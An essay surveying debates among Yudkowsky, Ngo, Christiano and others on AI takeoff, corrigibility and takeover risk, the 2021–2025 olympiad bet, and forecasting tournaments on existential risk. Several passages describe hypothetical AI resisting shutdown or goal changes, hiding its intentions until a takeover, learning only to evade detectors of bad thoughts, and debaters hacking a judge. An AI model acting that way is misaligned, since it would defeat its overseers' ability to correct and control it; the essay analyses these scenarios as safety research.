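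In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued mostly about self-improvement. He told Ngo that this was because Hanson had disputed how AI's abilities would grow. By 2021 AI had become much more capable without redesigning itself, and Yudkowsky thought he might have missed this possibility by concentrating on Hanson's objections. The people he argued with now mostly accepted that AI could go far beyond human ability, but they doubted that it would be so hard to control. So they argued about what a mind must be like to do very difficult things, and whether people could correct such a mind. (Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one point as his main argument, because what he talked about depended on what the other person doubted.)

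### A pivotal act and the planner it needs

Yudkowsky expected that, even if much else went well, only a few groups would have general AI at first, and that this period would last only three months to two years. After that, he thought, so many groups would have it that one of them would make it powerful enough to destroy the world. To prevent this, one of the first groups would have to use its AI for a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone from later destroying the world with AI. His usual example was building tiny self-copying machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He did not recommend this, and said he had an easier act in mind that he did not name. He used the example to show how powerful the AI would have to be. He argued that if people could do something sufficient without such an AI, they could do it now.

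Ngo suggested a breakthrough in alignment research as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought this would take an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in detail, and he considered such an AI even more dangerous than one that could design tiny machines. Ngo said this was a crux for him. He also suggested using AI to convince world leaders of the danger, or to monitor every AI project so that the United States and China could work together without fearing a secret race. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to persuade leaders so well would be superhumanly good at manipulating people, and that governments would not accept enough monitoring.

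The next step concerned where a plan for a pivotal act could come from. In a complicated world, almost all sequences of actions lead nowhere in particular. To find one that works, a system must in some way search through possible courses of events and choose actions for the outcomes they produce. Yudkowsky called this consequentialism. (In ethics the word means judging acts by their results, but he was describing how a system chooses, whatever its values.)

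Ngo asked about an AI that only writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought it might be slightly safer, but said that if it plans for imaginary situations, someone can make it dangerous by giving it the real situation as input. He gave the example of a hypothetical time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. It has no thoughts or desires, but it will kill its builders if that leads to more paperclips. Soares summarized the point as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition".

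Yudkowsky allowed that a safe planner might be possible, but his claim was about what the first workable methods would produce. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, someone could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. An AI trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have so much in common. He thought the skills needed to design tiny machines and to take over the world had much more in common than people realised.

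### The laser

On 12 September Soares wrote notes to explain why such a planner would resist correction. He began with a plan that undoes its own work by trading five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges, which loses an orange each round. He compared a plan that works to a laser, because its parts all push the same way. To hit a small and distant target, the laser also needs ways to refocus in fog and to change direction when it meets mirrors. In this analogy, people who shut the AI down are like fog, and people who change its goals are like mirrors. An AI that accepted correction would need a plan that adjusts for every disturbance except those two.

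Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. He added that a roomful of people at a workshop had once spent several days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down without steering them into doing so, and that others there had found a flaw in every proposal.

The analogy gives a good reason to expect that builders will have to add a willingness to accept correction, since a good planner will not have it automatically, but it doesn't show how hard that will be. The workshop is some evidence that it is hard with agents that maximise expected utility, which means weighing how good each outcome is by how likely it is. Yudkowsky said that anyone attempting the shutdown problem had to work with such agents, while Ngo hoped to train an AI that did not fit that description closely.

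### Whether the abstraction predicts anything

Ngo thought Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on consequentialism, as he had on recursive self-improvement in 2008. Ngo considered both to be powerful ideas that became messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky answered that his earlier argument had been correct about recursive self-improvement, but that AI had become capable by another route first. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it cannot hire programmers.

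Ngo replied that the argument had also needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement matter less. The argument about consequentialism needed the same premise. Yudkowsky accepted this and thought another surprising revolution in AI was quite possible. But he said that counting on the particular surprise that would save us was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball had matched. The surprise since 2008 is a mixed precedent, because it made self-improvement less central, as Ngo said, but also brought faster progress than Yudkowsky had argued for.

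Ngo and Yudkowsky then spent much of 14 September debating whether expected utility theory had ever made a successful new prediction. Ngo said that deep theories usually help explain unexpected things, and that he would trust this one more if it had done so. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions were too familiar for people to notice. His examples were that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money. He thought people had to reason from what they had already seen, because natural selection and humans were the only two examples of general optimisation they could study. He also asked whether Ngo had demanded new predictions from Christiano's essay on takeoff.

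Yudkowsky had a point about the double standard, but his examples support a weaker claim than the one he needed. People do weigh outcomes and choose between them, but they also drop plans when asked, keep promises that leave them worse off, and lose interest. To conclude that an AI would resist shutdown, Yudkowsky had to argue that such departures from the theory fade as ability grows. He thought they were already fading in a mathematician as gifted as John von Neumann. Ngo replied that the first AIs above human level will matter most, and that they could still depart from the theory in ways their trainers choose.

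### How much science a narrow AI could do

Ngo was hopeful partly because programs had beaten people at chess and Go and predicted the shapes of proteins while remaining useless at nearly everything else. He expected this pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. Evolution had shaped human brains to survive and compete for power, and hardly at all to do science, so he thought it should be easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

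Yudkowsky agreed about theorems, saying that if a computer-checkable proof could save the world, he would immediately switch to building an AI that proved theorems. He considered science more dangerous because it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments to test them. When Ngo asked how designing tiny machines differed from predicting protein shapes, Yudkowsky said the question might be a crux for him, because if the two tasks were not different in kind, people might safely design the machines with a successor to AlphaFold.

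On 4 October Ngo made another argument, based on how similar all human brains are. If an AI without general intelligence became better at science than a person of well below average ability, he argued, it would be odd for it to then get stuck between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would probably get stuck below both of them.

Ngo looked for a test on which his and Yudkowsky's predictions would differ. He suggested giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence a month to study an economics textbook, then testing them against GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had learned from the internet, so a fair comparison would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and practise writing their own. He also thought that an AI might hold its own against an economics professor by rearranging arguments it had read, and still be unable to do science.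 Ngo said that this made it harder to find a suitable test. Yudkowsky's view allowed for a lot of impressive AI before dangerous AI arrived, so even a long run of successes by narrow AI would be only weak evidence against it.

Ngo and Yudkowsky made more progress when Yudkowsky described what inventing a new field of engineering would involve. The AI would have to discard assumptions behind its earlier answers, find new ways to represent a problem and work out which questions to ask, all where it was impractical to simulate a billion practice examples. If an AI could do all that, he asked, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?" Ngo said this made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump. It also made him expect general AI to take longer, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow AI.

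### Training on bounded tasks

On 25 September Ngo set out his own view in a document that the others commented on. He expected three kinds of training to contribute to general AI: predicting text, code and video; getting rewards for doing well on bounded tasks, probably with people judging the results; and getting rewards for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. Most of the probability he gave to catastrophe came from the third, open-ended kind. He thought it was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals is slow and rich artificial environments would be hard to build. He expected AI trained on bounded tasks to have changed the world before anyone managed open-ended training.

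Yudkowsky thought the bounds on the tasks might help, though he put little weight on the human judges. He doubted that creating environments would delay anyone, because setting a hard problem is usually easier than solving one.

How much the bounds help depends on how far an AI's abilities extend beyond its training. Ngo had imagined an AI that could run experiments for hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky cited Transformer-XL, a language model that he recalled had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Neither man found a tenfold extension surprising. A hundredfold extension would have surprised Ngo a little, but not Yudkowsky. If an AI trained on one-day tasks, a tenfold extension would let it stay on course for ten days, and a hundredfold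 extension for more than three months.

Ngo also hoped that training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs tiny machines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished a thought about how to kill its operators.

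### The shape of the space of minds

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, read the first three conversations and commented on 18 September that the main crux seemed to be the "topology of the space of cognitive systems" and what it implied about takeoff. In his picture of Yudkowsky's view, an AI that gets close enough to the edge of a pit of generality falls in, and then improves until it is catastrophically powerful.

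Yudkowsky and Tallinn refined the picture into a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, AI improves through more computing power or longer training. Yudkowsky thought this stage could take months or even a couple of years. Past the edge, AI can improve itself to superintelligence, and he did not expect that to take years. He was sure that an AI well above von Neumann's level would be past the edge, and thought the edge might lie below human level. Tallinn said that Ngo, Christiano and many others accepted that the pit might exist but expected a slow and messy descent, with many chances to steer. Yudkowsky said he could not recall any history book in which events were slow and messy, well-meaning people therefore had many chances to steer, and everything turned out well.

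Tallinn mostly accepted that the gap between chimpanzees and humans was evidence for the pit. But he was puzzled that humans had stayed near the edge for about 100,000 years, gathering knowledge, instead of falling straight in, and that programs had taken decades to cross the range of human ability at board games. Yudkowsky thought the slow progress at board games was the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff, and noted that AlphaGo had lost a game to Lee Sedol.

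Tallinn and Yudkowsky also discussed whether a takeover could be slow. Tallinn pointed out that an AI would try to maximise its chance of winning, not its speed. Yudkowsky agreed that it might wait while its chance of success rose from 90% to 99.9999%, but it would hide its intentions in the meantime, so people would notice nothing until they all died at once. He thought there might be an earlier period when the AI plotted openly because it had not yet realised that it should hide. He predicted that its operators would train away the visible signs and carry on. If he was right about concealment, a takeover could look sudden even after years of gradual improvement. The scenario assumes an AI that models people well and can already build the weapons it needs. Yudkowsky allowed that a less capable AI might try to escape early and be caught.

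Soares tried to state Ngo's point in a summary that Tallinn called excellent. He thought Ngo could see why Yudkowsky was confident about superintelligence, and knew that Yudkowsky made few firm predictions about the next few years, but could not see why he was confident about the period in between. Yudkowsky seemed sure that there was a qualitative gap between AI that could end the danger, one way or another, and all the AI before it. He also seemed to expect AI to cross this gap while politics still looked much as it did in 2021. Soares compared two hypotheses. The first was that intelligence has a deeply general core that will matter in practice. The second was that it has no such core, or that people will not find it, or that the important events will happen before they do. On Soares's account, Ngo thought the success of deep learning, and of GPT-3 in particular, favoured the second hypothesis.

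### Why abilities might carry over better than goals

The series ended with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a November 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who edited a newsletter on the field. According to MIRI's index of the series, he and Yudkowsky discussed why alignment generalises less readily than capabilities.

The argument was that an AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry whatever its goals, so training that rewards success keeps correcting those beliefs. But an AI with the wrong goals would still be able to do well if it knew what its trainers reward. Soares had written in September that ordinary training tends to make an AI's beliefs true and its plans coherent, but that the coherence theorems don't determine what goals those plans should serve.

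Yudkowsky had given Tallinn a more concrete version. In it, developers find a way to detect bad thoughts and train the AI to stop having them, while also training it on increasingly hard problems. He expected the AI to learn deep, general ways of reasoning from the hard problems, but to learn from the corrections only to avoid thoughts the developers could detect. Its abilities would then carry over to a new task, such as designing tiny machines, without the corrections. A fix might work in every case the developers could check and then fail in the first case where failure was fatal.

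Yudkowsky's main example of training that missed its target was natural selection. It rewarded only the spread of genes, yet people do not set out to spread their genes as widely as possible. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them aim at it. An AI that learns from human writing could have a concept of obedience, and Ngo thought training could make obedience constrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains us. This difference removes one reason for the failure, but the AI could still learn to seek high ratings from people instead, which Ngo himself had mentioned as the substitute that researchers usually discussed.

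A reader commenting on the exchange applied a similar argument to debate, a proposal in which AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. The reader argued that debaters will probably think of breaking out and hacking the judge if they plan how to win, and will probably be too weak to do anything pivotal if they don't. Ngo was betting that there is a useful range between the two.

### What this means for fast takeover

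If general ability has a compact core, an AI that finds it may gain many abilities at once, including the ability to plan, and a good planner will treat correction as an obstacle. Sudden gains, long-term planning and resistance to correction, three of the things that make a takeover dangerous, would then tend to arrive together. If there is no such core, developers might see sudden gains in an AI with no long-term goals, or a capable planner that improves slowly and lets people change it.

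Because of this, two people can agree on the probability of each outcome but disagree on the probability that all of them happen. Suppose A and B both give a 50% chance to each of these: sudden gains, strongly goal-directed AI, and AI that resists correction. A thinks the three are unrelated, so the chance of all three is 12.5%. B thinks there is a 50% chance that a compact core exists, and that each of the three is 90% likely if it does and 10% likely if it doesn't. B's chance of all three is 36.5%, almost three times A's.

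They would also learn different things from the same event. If AI made a sudden gain, B's probability that it would be goal-directed would rise from 50% to 82%, and A's would not change. If sudden gains did not appear, B's would fall to 18%. GPT-3 could reason a little without pursuing goals of its own, which Ngo counted as evidence that AI can be intelligent without being goal-directed. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns, and was therefore little evidence about AI that had found the core.

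Yudkowsky himself distinguished between some of these claims. He told Ngo that he saw little connection between consequentialism and self-improvement, except that both belonged to one picture of how minds work. He told Tallinn that rapid improvement on the slide and the fall beyond the edge were separate claims. A compact core could therefore exist and still take years to reach. Ngo expected open-ended training to be dangerous even without such a core.

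### What moved

At the end of the conversation on 14 September, Ngo said he had a good outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not changed his mind much. He expected to move towards them after thinking about them, though probably not most of the way. He was surprised at how much the disagreement now depended on takeoff speeds. Soares had connected the two earlier that day, when he asked whether researchers would have long to practise on AI that was not yet dangerous.

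Eleven days later Ngo wrote that he now thought the risk from AI was higher than he had believed, without giving a number. He had compared possible agreements on AI with past efforts such as the Apollo programme and the response to Covid, and concluded that such agreements would take too much competent effort from governments to justify his earlier optimism. The arguments about consequentialism, on which Yudkowsky had spent the most time, were "less convincing than I expected".

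Shulman pointed out that all advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, in which one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential machines. Yudkowsky said this made it somewhat more plausible that countries could control AI chips with the level of cooperation seen in the First World War instead of the Second. Both guessed that if ASML disappeared, the rest of the world could not replace it in two years but could in ten. Yudkowsky put the overall chance of a "miracle" saving humanity below 10% and declined to be more exact.

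Shah commented on 21 September that Yudkowsky's point about regulation had led him to lean somewhat towards expecting less AI in wide use before dangerous AI arrived. He was not sure how much this changed his probability of doom. Soares admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him by how much shallow pattern-matching could do, but he still predicted that such pattern-matching would not be enough to save or destroy the world.

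Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader's notes on the series, identifies the two questions Soares had raised as the main cruxes: whether AI that is not itself dangerous could end the period of danger, and whether people would have long to study such AI first. The reader found the 14 September discussion frustrating because so much of it was about how people ought to reason and because Ngo seldom stated his own opinions. Yudkowsky and Soares had both asked for more concrete examples at the time. Yudkowsky later returned to the subject with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, and in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* they were still discussing when AI systems show consequentialism at all.

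## Predictions and bets, and how they came out, 2021 to 2025

In the months after their September 2021 conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for near-term events to which they assigned clearly different probabilities. They ended up with one bet, on a mathematics contest for high-school students.

### EfficientZero

The search restarted in early November, when Yudkowsky read about EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier MuZero had reportedly used 200 million frames. In a conversation he and Christiano later published, Yudkowsky said the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI.

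Dividing one number by the other gives a gain of up to 2,000-fold, which is an overstatement because MuZero had reached a higher standard of play. Christiano also doubted that MuZero's makers had tried to get good results from so few frames. As a fairer measure, Yudkowsky proposed the number of frames the best earlier program would need to match EfficientZero. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated about four times as many. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. Together, the three gains multiply to 32-fold, or an average of about 3.2-fold a year, so the new result was close to the trend. Christiano also noted that EfficientZero mostly combined MuZero's way of searching through future moves with a better way of predicting them, which a small academic group had published the year before.

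Few people had worked on learning Atari games from two hours of play, so Christiano's view allowed for a jump there. Yudkowsky replied that powerful AI might come from a neglected corner of the field too. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected the research that led to world-changing AI to be more crowded than language models were in 2021, and he thought the Atari problem was at least a thousand times more neglected than that.

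On 5 November Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, asked whether Yudkowsky had meant that a fourfold gain would falsify Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said he had first thought the gain was tenfold to a hundredfold, and that fourfold over two years was normal for software. Three weeks later he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". They agreed that the point was small and that the size of the gain was still uncertain.

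Christiano had asked for the point because, he argued, if Yudkowsky gained credit whenever something dramatic happened, Christiano should gain some whenever it didn't. Otherwise anyone could build up credit by pointing to occasional surprises, without losing any for all the dull results that were less likely on their view.

### Why most candidates failed

Yudkowsky said he did not know how to find a future event that Christiano would have strong opinions about. Whenever he tried, he said, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano's view described. He admitted that his own view had a similar problem, because it implied that most of the future is hard to predict. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in AI, from language benchmarks to industrial robots, and expected to do better than Yudkowsky in nearly every category.

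Yudkowsky and Christiano also compared their predictions about machine translation. Yudkowsky thought that very good translation was within reach and that too few people were looking for new ways to achieve it. Christiano's middle forecast for 2024 was real-time translation about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as possible. Both expected machine translation to make little money. Christiano put more weight on Google building it with familiar methods. Yudkowsky spread his probability over more possibilities, but added that boring predictions were often good ones on his view too. It would take many such questions to show which of them was better calibrated.

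The events on which Christiano and Yudkowsky did make different predictions would come too late to be useful. Christiano cared most about when AI would start to replace the people who design better robots, and whether that would be an hour or two years before an AI could take over. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AI replaced those designers, the world would be about to end or would already have ended. His view also did not require a dramatic benchmark result before then. In a story he was drafting about how the end might begin, Google publishes a technique that looks like a 20% improvement but lets another project's AI keep learning as it acts. On a graph, the improvement would look like steady progress.

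Yudkowsky's examples of things more likely in Christiano's world were $10 trillion spent on one AI model, fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and a world economy that doubles in four years before the world ends. In the comments on his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano said he did not expect many such programmers, and did not expect that much spending on one model until after people had faced the danger from AI. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the end of the world looked close, which Christiano admitted was "kind of unsatisfying".

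### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at about 8%, and their median date was 2039. Yudkowsky thought 8% was too low and gave "at least 16%".

Christiano first guessed that gold was well over five years away. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he settled on an 8% chance of gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. In February 2022 he published the terms, which required the AI to be built before the contest and to keep to the time limits. Yudkowsky had spoken more loosely about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast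 as exactly 16%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so he would earn one bit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% to Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of 1.095. Christiano would therefore have to win nearly eight such bets to make up for losing one.

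Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his views. He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would take it as a sign that he had been overconfident in his forecasts in general.

Without a gold medal, his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff should have fallen from 30% to about 28.3%. An 8% chance of moving to 50% accounts for 4 points of the original 30%, so the other 26 had to come from the 92% of cases without a gold. The promised rise to 50% also takes his odds on a hard takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.33. That is slightly more than one bit, so he offered to move a little further on takeoff than his scoring of the bet required.

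Christiano also said that gold would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields, which is what he and Yudkowsky mostly disagreed about. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, had almost no trend to extend and was not worth much money. The two had been able to agree on a bet partly because it avoided their main disagreement. If an AI won gold in only some of the years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, Christiano would change his view in the same direction but by less. He thought silver or bronze was perhaps 20% likely and would not change his mind for either.

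### Silver, then gold

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its specialised system AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving four of the six problems but taking days on some. Yudkowsky gained nothing from this under the terms of his bet with Christiano. Christiano later said the result matched his expectations fairly well. He had thought an automated theorem prover might solve the more mechanical kinds of problem, which would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years.

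Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain how he would judge the bet. He would count only fully correct answers to that year's olympiad problems. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. He would have put the probability at 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the same problems until the end of the year. He also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The market was then at 45%.

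OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced its own result two days later. Willison noted that both models solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

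The market would resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a comment on Christiano's 2022 post, it did resolve to "yes", with Christiano confirming the result. Yudkowsky therefore won the bet. He had said beforehand, in the comments on the market, that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had been settled and hoped they would write it up. It is less clear how the result affected Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff, because the hardest problem remained unsolved and he had promised only a smaller change in that case.

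Christiano had also given a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, and the models failed to solve it. It was Problem 6, the kind of difficult combinatorics that he had thought language models very unlikely to solve. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for it, so neither of them gained credit from the result. But Christiano had expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Most of his 8% for gold was for that outcome, so he must have thought a language model scoring 35 even less likely.

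Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about what AI could newly do. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 in difficulty and the sixth at 50, a level only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The five solved problems therefore required no new abilities, and failing the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Even on problem 1, the easiest, the models used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution handles in a sentence. Epoch AI was more impressed by their reliability, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved.

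This does not cancel Yudkowsky's bit, because Epoch AI was comparing July 2025 with the months just before it, while the bet compared it with what two people had thought possible in 2021. Most of the surprising progress had happened by the spring of 2025, but the two had agreed to measure it at the olympiad. AI has since gone far beyond contest mathematics. By September 2026 it had solved Millennium Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). In October OpenAI released 722 papers, each solving a well-known open problem, as the mathematician Olle Häggström described in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026).

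### What one bit is worth

Suppose an onlooker gave Yudkowsky's model a probability of 10% and Christiano's 90%, which is odds of 1:9. An AI winning a gold medal doubles those odds to 2:9, raising the probability of Yudkowsky's model to 2/11, or about 18%. If no AI had won gold by 2025, that probability would have fallen to about 9.2%.

One reader told Christiano that doubling the odds was far too strong, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would move the onlooker from 10% to only 10.4%. Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man and was imperfect evidence about their models.

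The 18% is the onlooker's probability that Yudkowsky's model is right, which is different from the probability of a fast takeover. Suppose the onlooker thinks a fast takeover is 50% likely if Yudkowsky's model is right and 5% likely if Christiano's is. The onlooker's probability of a fast takeover then rises from 9.5% to 13.2%.

This calculation also assumes that there are only two models. Christiano thought that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16%, and many of them had no particular belief in sudden takeoff. Faster progress in mathematics also fits a gradual takeoff that starts sooner, or an AI that is excellent at proofs and poor at most other things. In the 2023 discussion *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the person making the bet thought that once AI beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything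 fundamental. Others replied that a machine could be superb at mathematics and incompetent at most real-world tasks.

An onlooker might consider a hypothetical third model, in which progress is gradual but faster than Christiano expected and gold had a 30% chance.

| Model | Before | Chance it gave to gold | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | 10% | 16% | 10.4% |
| Christiano's | 60% | 8% | 31.2% |
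| Gradual but faster | 30% | 30% | 58.4% |

The odds of Yudkowsky's model against Christiano's still double, from 1:6 to 1:3, but the probability of Yudkowsky's model hardly changes because nearly all the probability that Christiano's loses goes to the third model. If a fast takeover is also 5% likely under the third model, its overall probability rises from 9.5% to 9.7%.

Christiano promised a larger move because gold would suggest that takeoff depends on engineering effort and social facts, not on a "slow march of smooth ML scaling". That reason lost force because general language models won the medals, and Epoch AI thought that giving an existing model more computing time for each answer would have closed much of the gap to gold.

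## Organised trials with forecasters and experts, 2022 to 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. All 169 participants had to give probabilities, which Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano had done only when they chose to. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on AI or on other threats to humanity.

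Participants forecast alone at first, then discussed the questions with others in their own group, forecasters or experts, before joining mixed teams and finally reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

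The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. But the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of a fast takeover, because AI could also kill people if someone misuses it or if people lose control of it slowly. The extinction figure isn't even an upper limit on the chance of a takeover, because an AI could take control of the world and leave people alive.

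Some people doubted that the participants had engaged with the arguments. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, wrote that discussion within teams seemed to decline as the tournament went on.

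### Two camps of eleven

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a follow-up partly to test these complaints. It ran through April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views carry out a study together under agreed rules.

The organisers recruited eleven sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. The search for this group began with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

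The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be decisive. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, where they summarised each other's views and then looked for the points on which their disagreement depended. Participants also argued on a private forum, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median member of the concerned group.

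The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
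| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Their reductions total 55 percentage points, 38 of them from three people who cited regulation or the growing public attention to AI risk. Shortly after GPT-4 came out, one of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public mood had changed. A fourth had learned that they had overestimated how badly other human species fared after modern humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

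Most participants changed their numbers, but arguments produced few changes that brought the camps closer together. Results from other adversarial collaborations were similarly mixed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

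The participants seem to have understood each other. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptical case closely matched what the sceptics wrote themselves, and the sceptics described the concerned group's case about as accurately. This is good evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for these 22 people. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

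### How they scored a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that would happen or not by 2030. The organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and put four through forecasts of about an hour. (Two of the four were longer versions of ten-minute questions.)

Each participant estimated P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), where U is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and C is a candidate crux. The organisers calculated P(U|not C) from those three estimates.

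They first measured how much a person would expect to learn about U from the answer to C. They used the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If someone moves from an estimate p to a better-informed estimate q, their expected log score improves by

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence and the logarithms are to base 10. The value of information averages this improvement over the two possible answers:

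VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

Knowing for certain whether U will happen would give the highest possible score, so the organisers also expressed each score as a percentage of that maximum. They chose logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

Next they measured how far a question would shrink the gap between two people, which they called its value of discrimination. The gap between estimates a and b is

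D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

and the value of discrimination is the present gap minus the gap they can expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D now − [p × D if C + (1 − p) × D if not C]

Here p is the geometric mean of the two people's odds for C, converted back to a probability. The score is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one.

The best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI for dangerous abilities. The median pair on this question were participants the report calls Blake and Yael.

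| | P(C) | P(U) now | P(U) if yes | P(U) if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, a sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

For Yael, a "yes" is worth KL(0.305, 0.229), or about 0.0066, and a "no" is worth about 0.0016. Weighting these by 31.5% and 68.5% gives a value of information of 0.0032, which is 1.35% of the crystal ball's value to Yael. Blake's value of information is about 4,000 times smaller.

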